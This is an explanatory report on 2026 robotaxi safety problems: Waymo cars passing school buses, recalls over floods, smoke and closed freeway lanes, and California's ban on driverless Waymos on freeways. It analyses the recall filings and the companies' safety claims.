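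Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made the more relevant claim in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, saying he was confident that the cars were better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no rate. Austin's 7,000 illegal passes a year come to about 190 per school week, and Waymo's 1.5 per week were about 0.8% of that. Its cars were better than average only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That seems a large share for one taxi fleet, even one that drives all day, but neither Waymo nor the district has published the figure.

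Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would help in judging the district's demand, since passengers who can't take a Waymo at eight in the morning may take a human-driven car instead. Judging whether the repair worked requires comparing the same Waymo cars before and after it.

### Floods, smoke and closed freeways

Robotaxi companies recalled their cars for several other faults in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault could have been in the cars for four years before the recall. The car had detected the water, so the problem was in how it responded, but Waymo gave no deeper cause. As an interim remedy,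 Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This lowers the risk but doesn't change how a car responds to deep water. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis in July after one of them drove into heavy smoke from a fire on 20 June, in a lane not yet closed off with cones. The car braked hard and tried to steer away, then backed out with remote help. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that Zoox knew of no other such case, but with so few cars on the road, one case is weak evidence that the fault is rare. Earlier that month, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had written to the industry that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will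 take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had used the same term for the Atlanta bus incident. By then, cameras in Austin had been recording more than one such incident a week.

Waymo's trouble on freeways followed the school bus pattern more closely. On 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars in June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, in which Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different repairs, because changing a car's priorities would not help it recognise a closure, and a car that recognised one could still drive into it if it ranked another hazard higher.

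Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but continued tests with people behind the wheel (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

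Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The state still acted because of the specific behaviour, which is reasonable when a car can enter a lane where people are working on foot.

On 20 November Waymo issued another recall, over its cars' handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where a person directs traffic by hand (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). About a year earlier, Austin police had said they were raising the junction problem with Waymo at monthly meetings, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Officers had seen the cars drive around them and ignore their directions when the traffic light was green.
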